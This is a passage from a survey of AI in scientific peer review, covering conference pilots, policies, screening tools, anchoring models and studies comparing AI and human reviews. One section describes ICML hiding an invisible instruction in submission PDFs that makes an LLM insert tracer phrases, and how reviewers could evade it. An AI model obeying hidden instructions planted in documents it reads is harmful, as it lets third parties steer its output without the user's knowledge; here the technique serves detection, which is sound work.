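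These results need some care. Only 2,009 of the responses concerned AI reviews, fewer than one for every eleven AI reviews written, and 575 of those came from authors. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that respondents selected themselves. Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI, so enthusiasm or hostility towards AI could raise or lower the ratings.

The pooled comparison is also probably biased against human reviews. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they probably judge reviews of their own papers more harshly than committee members do. Comparing ratings within each group avoids this problem, and the preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors than among committee members.

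Some of the reviews counted as human may also have been written with AI help. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the pilot provides no information about reviewers' own use of AI.

Among AAAI-26 committee members who responded, 46.6% said the AI review had found concerns that a human would struggle to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. These answers are self-reported and can't be checked using the pilot's data. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group for determining whether the AI reviews changed which papers were accepted.

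A journal with fewer papers can use AI more interactively. The team preparing the Alignment journal, a planned venue for research on making AI systems do what people intend, describes a test by the editors of *NEJM AI*, a medical journal. The editors used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as extra reviewers of clinical trial papers and questioned the models at length about the statistics. The models caught some design flaws that human reviewers had missed. The editors tried this only on manuscripts that several of them already expected to accept, so the AI could not rescue a paper they had turned down.

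### Screening

AI has a more direct role in decisions when it screens submissions than it had in the AAAI pilot, although screening attracts less attention. Publishers have automated parts of screening for years. The Alignment journal's team reports that Springer Nature ran a tool called Editor Evaluation on nearly half a million manuscripts in 2025, checking for items including ethics declarations, data-availability statements and clinical-trial registration. At Frontiers, another publisher, integrity checks help filter out roughly 35% of submissions before an editor sees them. It is unclear how much of that 35% is due to software, or how many of those papers an editor would have wanted.

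The retrospective by ICLR (2026) shows more clearly how screening can lead to rejection. The conference ran software over its 19,525 valid submissions to find references to papers that do not exist, a common sign of careless LLM use. The software extracted the references and looked each one up in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references and program chairs then checked them all again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected every confirmed case and let authors appeal.

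Detecting fabricated references is probably close to the best case for using AI near the decision on a paper. A person can establish fairly quickly whether a reference exists, and the answer usually settles the matter, so people can meaningfully check what the software flags. A tool that flagged papers as unoriginal would be much harder to supervise. Even with references, the software determined which papers people checked, so a fabricated reference that it missed would probably have gone through.

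Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, say that conferences rarely disclose their use of LLMs for screening, and they argue that this secrecy undermines trust. It also makes the screening hard for authors to contest.

The Alignment journal plans to use an AI system that would at first only tell editors about serious problems they could check themselves. If it proved accurate, the journal would let it return flagged papers to their authors before any editor had read them. Authors could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed whatever was valid. Under the counterfactual test, the AI's output would determine the initial decision, but authors could reverse that decision themselves with little effort, which makes the system much less worrying than automatic rejection.

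### Venues where AI does the reviewing

A few venues have handed most of the reviewing to AI. The best known is Agents4Science 2025, an online conference where AI agents were the main authors and reviewers, with people as co-authors and co-reviewers. Its organisers, Federico Bianchi and colleagues, built agents that take a paper as a PDF and return a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and a rating, which the AAAI system does not give. Human experts then assessed the papers that the agents had rated highly and had a say in the final selection, but the agents largely determined which papers they chose from.

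*Mirror*, a journal of AI interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), describes itself as fully automated. It publishes research on LLMs that other LLMs have conducted and written up. People chose the subject and set up the journal, but machines do the routine work.

Both venues show that the process can run. They are weaker evidence on whether researchers would accept it for their own work, because authors had less at stake. Nobody is likely to lose a job over a rejection from an experiment in AI-written science. Acceptances are also hard to interpret, because nobody can easily tell how an ordinary conference would have judged a good paper written by an AI agent.

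### Unsanctioned reviews

Many reviewers have also had AI write whole reviews outside any official trial. In November 2025, after researchers appealed for help on social media, the AI-detection company Pangram analysed the papers and reviews at ICLR 2026. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. The papers contained less AI writing, with 9% of them more than half AI text.

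The 21% comes to 15,899 reviews. Baumann and colleagues identified 8,015 papers, about 41% of those under review, with at least one AI-generated review and at least one other review. AAAI gave each paper one clearly labelled AI review, while a large share of ICLR authors received one, usually without being told.

The detector may misclassify some reviews, but probably not enough to change the overall finding. When Pangram ran a similar test on reviews from ICLR 2022, before ChatGPT, it classed nearly all of them as fully human. The meaning of "fully AI-generated" is a harder problem. A reviewer who reads the paper, makes rough notes and has an LLM turn them into prose may get the same label as one who never opens the PDF, even though only the first is judging the paper.

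Sources disagree on whether these reviews broke the rules. Jayaram and colleagues say they violated conference policy, whereas Baumann and colleagues list ICLR 2026 among the conferences that allow LLMs to write reviews. ICLR's published policy required reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM and held them responsible for whatever they submitted. It did not forbid them to have an LLM write a review from scratch, but warned that doing so could breach the code of ethics if the review contained falsehoods or the reviewer had compromised the paper's confidentiality. An accurate AI-written review was therefore within the rules, but only if the reviewer disclosed the LLM's use and kept the paper confidential. Pangram's 21% includes both disclosed and undisclosed reviews, so it is not a count of violations.

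In November 2025, ICLR warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims could have their own papers desk-rejected. It ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs were to treat a flag as one sign of low quality among others. ICLR said it did not want to punish reviewers who had used an LLM for the writing if their judgements were reasonable.

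Any effect on acceptances will be hard to find, because a leak disrupted the process during the discussion period. Someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing platform and released the names of many authors and reviewers. Threats and attempts at collusion followed. ICLR reset all scores to what they had been before authors responded, froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs, who had to estimate how each discussion would have ended.

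### ICML's two policies

ICML 2026 published two policies to try to accommodate both opponents and supporters of LLM use in reviewing. Policy A banned LLMs from reviewing altogether. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand the paper, find related work and polish the finished review, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or write the review. Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers only if they were willing to follow it as reviewers too. In surveys beforehand, about 40% of reviewers strongly preferred something like Policy A and about 30% strongly preferred something like Policy B.

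ICML also checked for reviewers who broke Policy A. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers put an instruction in every PDF, invisible to human readers, telling an LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. Reviewers who uploaded the PDF to an LLM and pasted the output into their review would probably include both phrases without noticing. A person then checked every match.

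ICML's organisers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed to use no LLM had used one in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who review as a condition of submitting their own papers. ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews.

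The evidence against these reviewers is strong. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole conference at 0.0001. ICML also applied the ban, Policy A, only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. But it rejected the papers regardless of their quality, and the penalty fell on co-authors who may have known nothing about the reviews. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews. Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging the quality of the flagged reviews, which may have been no worse than their replacements.

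The figures of 1% at ICML and 21% at ICLR are not enough to conclude that the ban worked. The ICML figure counts only violations by Policy A reviewers, as a percentage of all reviews, and the hidden instruction catches only the most careless violators. Reviewers could avoid it by copying the text out of the PDF or rewriting the output, and word of the method spread early in the review period. Some models also ignored the instruction. The true number of violations must be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

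ICML enforced Policy A against hundreds of people, so Baumann and colleagues overstate the problem when they call a policy like ICML's impossible to enforce. Their claim is closer to the truth for Policy B, which forbids asking an LLM for a judgement. A reviewer who may already discuss the paper with an LLM can easily ask what is wrong with it, and the final review may show no trace of the question.

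### The rules in late 2026

The rules vary widely, sometimes within one conference. In the table, the rule for ICLR 2027 comes from ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, and Elsevier's comes from a quotation in Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*. The rules for Nature Portfolio and Taylor & Francis come from a summary by the Alignment journal's team.

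| Venue or publisher | What reviewers may do with AI |
|---|---|
| AAAI | Improve the wording of a review, but not generate its content |
| ICLR 2027 | Use it in a limited way, if they disclose it and also file their own original assessment |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Use an LLM built into the reviewing platform, as part of a randomised experiment |
| NeurIPS 2026, evaluations and datasets track | Nothing |
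| Elsevier | Nothing that assists the scientific review |
| Taylor & Francis | Improve the language of a review |
| Nature Portfolio | Use it with disclosure, but not upload the manuscript to an outside service |

AAAI uses its own system to generate AI reviews but does not let its reviewers generate them. It treats the two differently because it controls where the manuscript goes and labels the result when it uses its own system, but can't count on either when a reviewer uses a private chatbot. AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference, where reviewers will see the AI review only after submitting their own. Lin and colleagues had recommended this order, and the Alignment journal also plans to follow it. The senior AAAI members who decide which papers pass the first phase will still have the AI review when they make that decision.

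ICLR's new rule is also meant to protect the reviewer's own opinion. Anyone who uses an LLM to write or edit part of a review must paste in the assessment they wrote without it, along with their exchanges with the model. Authors never see this material, but senior area chairs and program chairs can compare it with the final review, and ICLR treats a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation. A determined cheat could have an LLM write the "original" assessment too. The rule may work better on reviewers who are merely in a hurry, since submitting their own rough text, which ICLR says it would prefer, is now less trouble than using an LLM.

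Of these venues, only NeurIPS is testing the main alternatives against each other. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, use an LLM freely, or use one with structured guidance. If the conference publishes the results, they should show much more about how AI assistance changes reviews than a survey of people who chose to answer would.

Funders have been more restrictive. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Later that year, the US National Science Foundation told reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, adopted a policy in 2024 that bars assessors from using generative AI in their assessments. Grant proposals contain ideas not yet carried out, so a leak could do more damage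 than the early release of a finished paper. Confidentiality was a major reason for both American funders' rules. Running an AI system on a funder's own computers would largely address that concern.

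## Whether the human still decides

Defenders of coexistence usually argue that AI only advises and a person decides. AAAI said this about its pilot, and most other official trials rely on the same assurance. But the person who signs a decision may have taken it from the AI, in which case the AI's role would count as decisive under the counterfactual test.

This can happen through anchoring, the tendency to keep one's judgement too close to the first number or opinion one sees. Anchoring can lead to over-reliance, which means following an AI's output when one's own judgement would have been better. Following an AI that is right is not over-reliance, even if one follows it completely.

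An AI meant only to advise could end up deciding which papers are accepted, without anyone choosing this. Reviewers who are short of time may rely on the AI's report. If they all see the same report, or privately use similar chatbots, they may begin to make the same mistakes, and an editor with three reviews would then have fewer than three independent readings of the paper. After some years, fewer researchers may be able to review well without AI, which would make it hard to go back.

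The evidence for these steps is uneven. Reviewers say that time pressure makes them rely on AI. Shared advice produces shared errors as a matter of simple mathematics, but the size of the effect in live reviewing is unknown. The loss of skill is still conjecture.

### Time pressure

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,486 ICML 2026 reviewers and chairs. Among reviewers barred from using LLMs, 22.5% said they had used one anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted to at least one prohibited use, and 14.8% said they had used an LLM to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. Many blamed their workload. One said an LLM had sometimes led them to change their final judgement.

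Most LLM users said they checked the LLM's output very or extremely carefully. This is only mildly reassuring, because people may not notice that they have anchored on it. Similarly, 13.8% of committee respondents in the AAAI pilot said the AI review had changed their evaluation, but others may have been influenced without noticing.

Area chairs use LLMs too. Of the 160 who responded, 46.9% had used one for their duties, and nearly half of those who described their use had asked it to synthesise the reviews. An area chair who relies on such a summary would find it hard to notice if the reviewers also relied on AI.

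Kim and colleagues also compared ICML's two policies in a randomised experiment. They took the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either policy and moved a random tenth to the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy and compared their scores on 940 papers that had reviewers under both policies. The average difference was 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

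So the choice of policy hardly affected decisions, but this is weaker evidence against anchoring than it seems. The permissive policy barred reviewers from asking AI for a verdict, so many had no AI opinion to anchor on. The policies also only partly changed behaviour. Pangram classed 48.2% of sampled reviews from reviewers assigned to the ban as human-written, against 35.4% from those assigned to the permissive policy. If that gap means only about 13 in every 100 reviewers changed what they did, the confidence interval is still compatible with an effect of about half a point on each of their scores. Self-reported use differed much more between the policies, which would imply a smaller effect. In any case, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) points out that AI-assisted text does not show whose judgement a review expresses.

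Averages can also hide anchoring, which would make reviewers too kind to papers an AI rates highly and too harsh on those it rates poorly.

### A journal that shares one AI report

In *Fighting Fire with Fire* (*Management Science*, 2026), Bhargava, Bana and colleagues model a journal that gives all its reviewers the same AI report. The journal runs its own AI on every submission to get a structured critique with no recommendation to accept or reject. A submission's authors may withdraw it or write a reply, but they can't change the manuscript at this stage. Reviewers then receive the manuscript, the critique and the reply, and the editor decides based on the reviewers' reports.

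The model treats a paper's quality as a single number that everyone estimates with some error. A reviewer's own error has variance H, which falls with skill and with time spent, though each extra hour helps less than the one before. The AI's error has variance A. Each reviewer's report is a weighted average of their own estimate and the AI's, with weight w on the AI, and the editor averages the reports of n reviewers. The error variance of the editor's estimate is

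w²A + (1 − w)²H/n.

As the journal adds reviewers, the second term shrinks but the first does not, because every report contains the same AI error. Stronger anchoring means a larger w.

An AI that is noisier than any of the reviewers can still help, because its mistakes differ from theirs and averaging cancels some of them out. In an example from Bhargava and colleagues, an unaided reviewer has an error variance of 1.43 and the AI has one of 2. Averaging three unaided reviewers brings the variance down to 0.476. If the journal instead uses two reviewers, gives each 50% more time, and shows them the AI's report, the variance is 0.463 when that report gets a weight of 0.2. If the AI is somewhat more accurate and also makes reviewers' time 28% more productive, the journal can cut total reviewing time by a tenth and still lower the variance to 0.427.

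The gain in the basic example is small and depends heavily on the weight. The other figures in this table come from the same formulas, with total reviewing time held constant, and lower figures are better.

| Reviewers | AI's weight 0.2 | AI's weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three, without AI | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Two, with the AI report | 0.463 | 0.650 |
| Three, with the AI report | 0.385 | 0.619 |

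A journal with two AI-assisted reviewers does better than one with three unaided reviewers only if the reviewers give the AI's assessment a weight between about 0.15 and 0.31. With three AI-assisted reviewers, any weight up to 0.38 helps, but above that anchoring cancels the gain.

Bhargava and colleagues attribute the result to the AI letting the journal use fewer reviewers and give each more time. But in their own example, dropping the third reviewer reduces accuracy, and the AI's contribution makes up for the loss. The formula may exaggerate the third reviewer's value, since it ignores the time a reviewer needs to read a paper before saying anything useful about it. Even so, a journal that wanted accuracy would do better to add the AI and keep all three reviewers.

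The formulas also show that the three reviewers can make the panel less accurate by each trying to make their own report as accurate as possible. The best weight on the AI for an individual report is H/(A + H), or 0.42, while the best weight for the panel is only 0.19. If all three choose 0.42, the panel's variance is 0.509, which is worse than with no AI. The average becomes less accurate even though each report improves, because the reports now share the AI's error.

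When reviewers have half as long to read, the weight on the AI that works best for each of them rises further, to 0.53. The panel then does slightly better with the AI than without it, but only because the reviewers' own readings have become so poor.

An editor who knew how much weight reviewers gave the AI's opinion could discount its contribution to their reviews. Bhargava and colleagues argue that a journal with its own AI could estimate that weight by experiment, whereas it can't see what reviewers get from private chatbots. This is probably the best argument for an official system, since the realistic alternative is often hidden AI use rather than three independent human reviews.

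Giving the AI a high weight can also be correct. If the AI's error variance were 0.2 instead of 2, the best weight for the panel to give it would be 0.70. The AI would then largely determine the outcome, even though nobody would be over-relying on it. Preventing over-reliance and keeping people in charge are therefore different goals, and they conflict more as AI improves.

Bhargava and colleagues chose the weights and the productivity gain for illustration rather than measuring them. They also assume that the AI's errors are unbiased and unrelated to the reviewers' errors. Both assumptions favour the AI. If fluent writing impresses both the AI and the reviewers, averaging removes less error than the formula implies, and a consistent bias against unusual methods would not average out at all.

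### How many independent reviewers are left

The loss of independence is easier to grasp as a number of reviewers. If n equally accurate reviewers make errors that have a correlation of r between each pair, averaging their scores works as well as averaging the scores of

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

reviewers with independent errors. At r = 0.1, three reviewers are worth 3/1.2 = 2.5. At r = 0.5, they are worth 3/2 = 1.5. Recruiting more people doesn't solve the problem, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.5, even a hundred reviewers are worth slightly less than two.

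In the example with three AI-assisted reviewers, a weight of 0.2 makes r about 0.08 and leaves 2.6 effective reviewers, while a weight of 0.5 makes r about 0.58 and leaves 1.4. The effective number doesn't measure accuracy by itself, because the AI also changes how accurate each reviewer is. At a weight of 0.2, the 2.6 effective reviewers are better informed and are more accurate together than three unaided ones.

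Published correlations between reviewers' scores should not be used as r, because scores can agree when reviewers make the same errors or when they recognise the same quality, and only the errors count towards r. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) cites a reanalysis of a 2014 NeurIPS experiment that attributed half the variation in scores to reviewers' subjectivity. If the other half reflected real quality that every reviewer could see, two reviewers' scores would have a correlation of 0.5 even if their errors were completely independent. Anyone who used 0.5 as r would then count three independent reviewers as one and a half. The similarity in wording between AI reviews, which Baumann and colleagues measured, should not be used as r either.

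To estimate r directly, researchers need to know which judgements were wrong, for instance by planting flaws in papers. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require knowing a paper's true quality. A journal would randomly vary which reviewers receive the AI's report and compare how much they disagree. But less disagreement could mean either that two reviewers copied the same mistake or that the report led both to the same real flaw, so planted flaws would still be useful.

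The ICML trial offers weak evidence that LLM use did not make reviewers' errors more correlated. Shared errors do not average out, so more correlated errors should have spread papers' average scores further apart, provided that individual scores varied as much as before. The standard deviation of the averages was 0.72 under the permissive policy and 0.74 under the ban. But many papers under the permissive policy also had reviewers working under the ban, which would dilute any effect.

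### Catching the AI's mistakes

Testing whether people catch an AI's mistakes is easier when the right answer is known. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, ran such a test on debt cases from Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment when the defendant does not respond, but the creditor's documents must still meet legal requirements. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen of them. In a sample of roughly 90 requests reviewed without AI, the court had rejected none on the requirements studied, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

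Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explained why, quoting the case file. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster. They made 62% fewer errors in checking what the debt's balance was when the original lender wrote it off.

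Students using the assistant also caught most of its mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations where unaided students had judged correctly, but such cases were few, and the benefit of following good advice was larger. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone. That difference may be due to chance, but it does not suggest that they simply accepted its recommendations.

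This is good evidence for using AI on similar tasks in peer review, such as checking whether the numbers in an abstract match the tables. A quotation can settle these questions, unlike the question of whether a paper is important, so checking the AI's answer is quicker than finding one's own. The students had up to ten minutes per case, so the experiment did not test the time pressure that court staff face. It also measured people one at a time, so it could not have detected the problem in the journal model, where each reviewer improves but the panel gets worse.

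*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether peer reviewers working without AI stick too closely to their original scores after authors respond. The randomised trial of 108 researchers was designed so that revised scores should match a control group's if nobody anchored, and it found no significant difference. A trial of this size could miss a modest effect, and a reviewer's own first impression is a different kind of anchor from a journal's AI report.

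Reviewers may find an official AI report harder to resist. Bhargava and colleagues cite experiments by Liel and Zalmanson (2025) in which people often adopted wrong AI recommendations even on tasks they could do perfectly alone. One reason was that they felt uncomfortable disagreeing with an algorithm that an institution had endorsed. People conformed less when they thought their decisions had serious consequences, so at least the reviewers who think their own reviews matter should conform less.

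### Loss of reviewing skill

An experienced reviewer who reads an AI's list of flaws already knows how to find flaws, but a doctoral student who always starts from the list may never learn. Doctoral students made up 37% of the respondents to the ICML survey who gave their position. If enough reviewers never learned to find flaws themselves, a venue could keep its human decision-makers and still have nobody able to tell when the AI was wrong.

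It is plausible but unproven that AI assistance weakens peer reviewers' skills over time. Kim and colleagues cite research in other fields suggesting that AI assistance can reduce opportunities to develop expertise, as well as research in which it supported learning. Among the ICML reviewers who used LLMs, 38.2% said this had made them more engaged in reviewing and 9.1% said it had made them less engaged, but these answers don't show whether their reviewing improved. Bhargava and colleagues list long-term laziness among the questions their model can't answer. A venue could study the effect by having the same reviewers occasionally assess a paper without AI over several years.

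### Keeping reviewers independent

The most popular remedy is to have reviewers write their own review before they see the AI's, as Lin and colleagues recommended and AAAI now plans. Research on other tasks supports it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that people over-rely on AI less if they have to make a decision first. The trial by Liu and colleagues found no sign that reviewers then cling to what they had written. Apart from the time it takes, the rule's main weakness is that reviewers can consult a private chatbot before they write.

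Gans identifies a further problem with delaying the AI's report. If reviewers know in advance which issues the report will cover, they may leave those issues to the AI. They would still form their opinions independently of the report, but its expected coverage would influence what they examine. A venue could keep the list of issues secret, but this would make the review process somewhat less transparent.

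Gans also suggests giving the report to only one reviewer. The formulas from *Fighting Fire with Fire* show that this reduces error when reviewers rely heavily on the report. With three reviewers who give the report a weight of 0.5, the error variance is 0.619 if all of them see it and 0.413 if only one does, compared with 0.476 without AI. With a weight of 0.2, sharing it with everyone is better, at 0.385 against 0.428. Giving it to one reviewer therefore loses some accuracy if reviewers use the AI sparingly but avoids a larger loss if they rely on it heavily. A journal that does not know how much its reviewers rely on AI should probably give the report to only one of them.

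Another remedy is to withhold the AI's score or verdict. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a version of this on fact-checking. They recruited people online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and showed each group different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. They focused on 280 sentences where the AI was unsure and was right only about 60% of the time.

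Showing people only search results and selected quotations worked best. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not lower it on sentences the AI had judged wrongly. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing the verdict alone, or the reasoning without a verdict, did not cause a statistically significant reduction in accuracy.

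This supports leaving scores out of AI reviews, although a list of six serious flaws still implies a verdict. If the fact-checking result also applies to peer review, the safest AI report would point reviewers to the relevant passages, calculations and earlier papers, and leave them to work out what is wrong.

The benefit of assistance also faded as the pool of raters became more experienced. In a later round, quotations no longer improved accuracy on these sentences, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, reduced it. Expert reviewers may resemble the experienced raters more than the beginners, so help that works in a short trial with novices could be useless or harmful to experts.

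In the most accurate arrangement that Jain and colleagues tested, the AI decided alone on the roughly 85% of sentences where it was confident, and several people, helped by the quotations, voted on the rest. This reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. A similar rule in peer review would openly let the AI decide most papers and leave the doubtful ones to people. It would work only if the AI's confidence reliably indicated when it was likely to be wrong, and if people were still better than the AI on the papers it passed to them.

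## Whether AI reviews as well as people

An AI could match human reviewers by writing reviews that are as useful, finding as many real errors, or reaching decisions that are as sound. Doing well at one does not guarantee doing well at the others. For example, a program that finds every flaw may be unable to tell which ones justify rejecting a paper.

The evidence now suggests that AI is better than people at finding errors, provided that the model is strong and is told to look for them. AI probably also writes better reviews, although authors do not always agree. It is still untested whether its decisions to accept or reject papers are as sound as people's, partly because nobody knows for certain which papers deserve acceptance.

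### The written review

King and Worthington compared AI with people working under unusually good conditions and found AI ahead on every measure they could construct. They used all 124 eligible papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before authors submit them to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews of these papers between 2019 and 2026, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper with only the instructions given to the human reviewers, and separately with a prompt written for it and access to web search.

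GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and framing. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. King and Worthington found that the AI review won in 87 to 100% of pairs, depending on the comparison. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI. Turner reports that they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases.

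An AI judge may prefer text that another AI wrote. King and Worthington therefore rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and, separately, compared only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews kept their lead in both checks. They also contained about a third as many incorrect claims about the papers and cited no invented sources, so confident errors do not explain their lead. GPT-5.5 saw only the two reviews in the overall comparison, but giving it the full manuscript as well made almost no difference. According to Dolan, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

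These checks deal with style better than with substance. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, repeats a criticism by Baumann and colleagues that AI models make similar judgments. If so, GPT-5.5 may give weight to the same problems as Claude, and rewriting a human review changes its wording but not its priorities. The editors are a check on this, but Li doubts that they could judge scientific depth without reading the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects further objections, including that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects, that nearly all the papers were quantitative, and that an LLM drew up the areas in which the reviews were compared, although experts looked them over.

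A score of 26 out of 30 is too lopsided to be due to chance. But the three editors could all prefer long, orderly reports, and they could have missed a brief remark that only a specialist would recognise as devastating. These objections are a good reason to doubt the size of the AI's lead, but a weaker reason to think that people were ahead.

Li would rather judge AI reviews by asking the authors and reviewers of the same papers. In a study by Lemberger and colleagues (2026), which Li cites, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors in the AAAI pilot preferred the AI reviews on most criteria, but Li points out that they did not have to answer the AI point by point, which journals usually require authors to do. An author may welcome a list of 30 criticisms if 25 can be ignored, but find it exhausting to reply to each one in writing. Li also concedes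 that authors may favour whichever review gives them less to do.

Li concludes that no study has evaluated how AI reviews affect an ordinary review cycle in realistic conditions. King and Worthington did not try to, and did not measure whether papers improved after revision. rapidPeer's reviewers are also told not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal, which is why Turner would still leave the choice of papers to an editor. Turner was otherwise persuaded, and now thinks that an earlier proposal Turner co-wrote, which kept judgements of novelty and feasibility for people, may have been too cautious about the part of reviewing that helps authors.

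AI has a smaller lead when experts judge the reviews. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to judge reviews of 82 papers in their own subfields, all from *Nature* or its sister journals and most from *Nature Communications*. The AI reviewers (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) worked from the same pre-review manuscripts as the journal's own reviewers. The scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 separate criticisms. They judged whether each one was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and then whether the reviewer had backed it with enough evidence.

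GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of the three, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The other two models were statistically indistinguishable from the top-rated human, and all three beat the lowest-rated one. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

The design helped the AI reviewers in two ways. They were limited to five criticisms per paper and averaged 4.2, whereas the human reviews averaged 8.8, including minor remarks that a reviewer limited to five would have dropped. If the scores are read as the share of criticisms that passed on all three counts, a GPT-5.2 review contained two or three good criticisms and a human review of average length contained about four. The AI reviewers also had to attach quotations to each criticism, which human reviewers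 normally do not, and this probably raised their marks for evidence.

The lead mostly disappears when the comparison covers whole reviews. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, according to the project page at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). That is still a good result, because the top-rated human was the best of about three, and a fourth person of equal ability would be expected to come first only a quarter of the time. Including ties raises the 48.6% somewhat, but GPT-5.2 was very likely better than the typical reviewer of these papers.

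Kim, Yoon and colleagues also list 16 of the AI's recurring weaknesses that human reviewers did not share. Three account for most of the incorrect criticisms: a poor grasp of a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long papers and supplementary files, and treating minor issues as major ones. A journal editor could easily miss the first, since recognising it takes the specialist knowledge that the AI lacked.

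AI and human reviewers also noticed different things. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, compared with 25.8% for another human. About a quarter of the AI's points had no human counterpart. Coverage rises steeply with more AI reviews. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), ten AI reviewers running on Claude Opus 4.7 recovered 85% of the comments people had made on 20 computer architecture submissions. But any reviewer can cover more of the human comments by producing more comments, and somebody has to read the extra ones.

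Two medical comparisons that King and Worthington cite had conflicting results. Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) looked at 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without telling them which reviews AI had written. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

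These two results may not conflict. Several reviewers with different training tend to raise more varied points than one chatbot, while an editor rating the same reviews may reward one for being complete and easy to follow. The systems and their tasks also differ. A chatbot answering a short request is a much weaker reviewer than Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting with detailed guidelines. The statistical methods in rapidPeer's mostly quantitative papers are common to many fields, so an LLM's training data contains more examples of them than of the laboratory conventions of one branch of biology.

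The result probably depends most on who judges the reviews. The AI's lead was almost total when GPT-5.5 judged, slightly smaller when editors did, and smaller again when scientists from the paper's own subfield did. In Lemberger and colleagues' study, authors preferred the human reviews. AAAI's authors preferred the AI reviews, though, and the models differed from study to study. Still, the pattern suggests that people who know a paper well see faults in AI reviews that other readers miss.

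### Finding errors

Researchers can measure error detection more objectively by planting mistakes in papers and counting how many a reviewer finds. Human reviewers miss most of them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites three trials in which reviewers found about two of eight errors, a third of ten, and 2.6 of nine.

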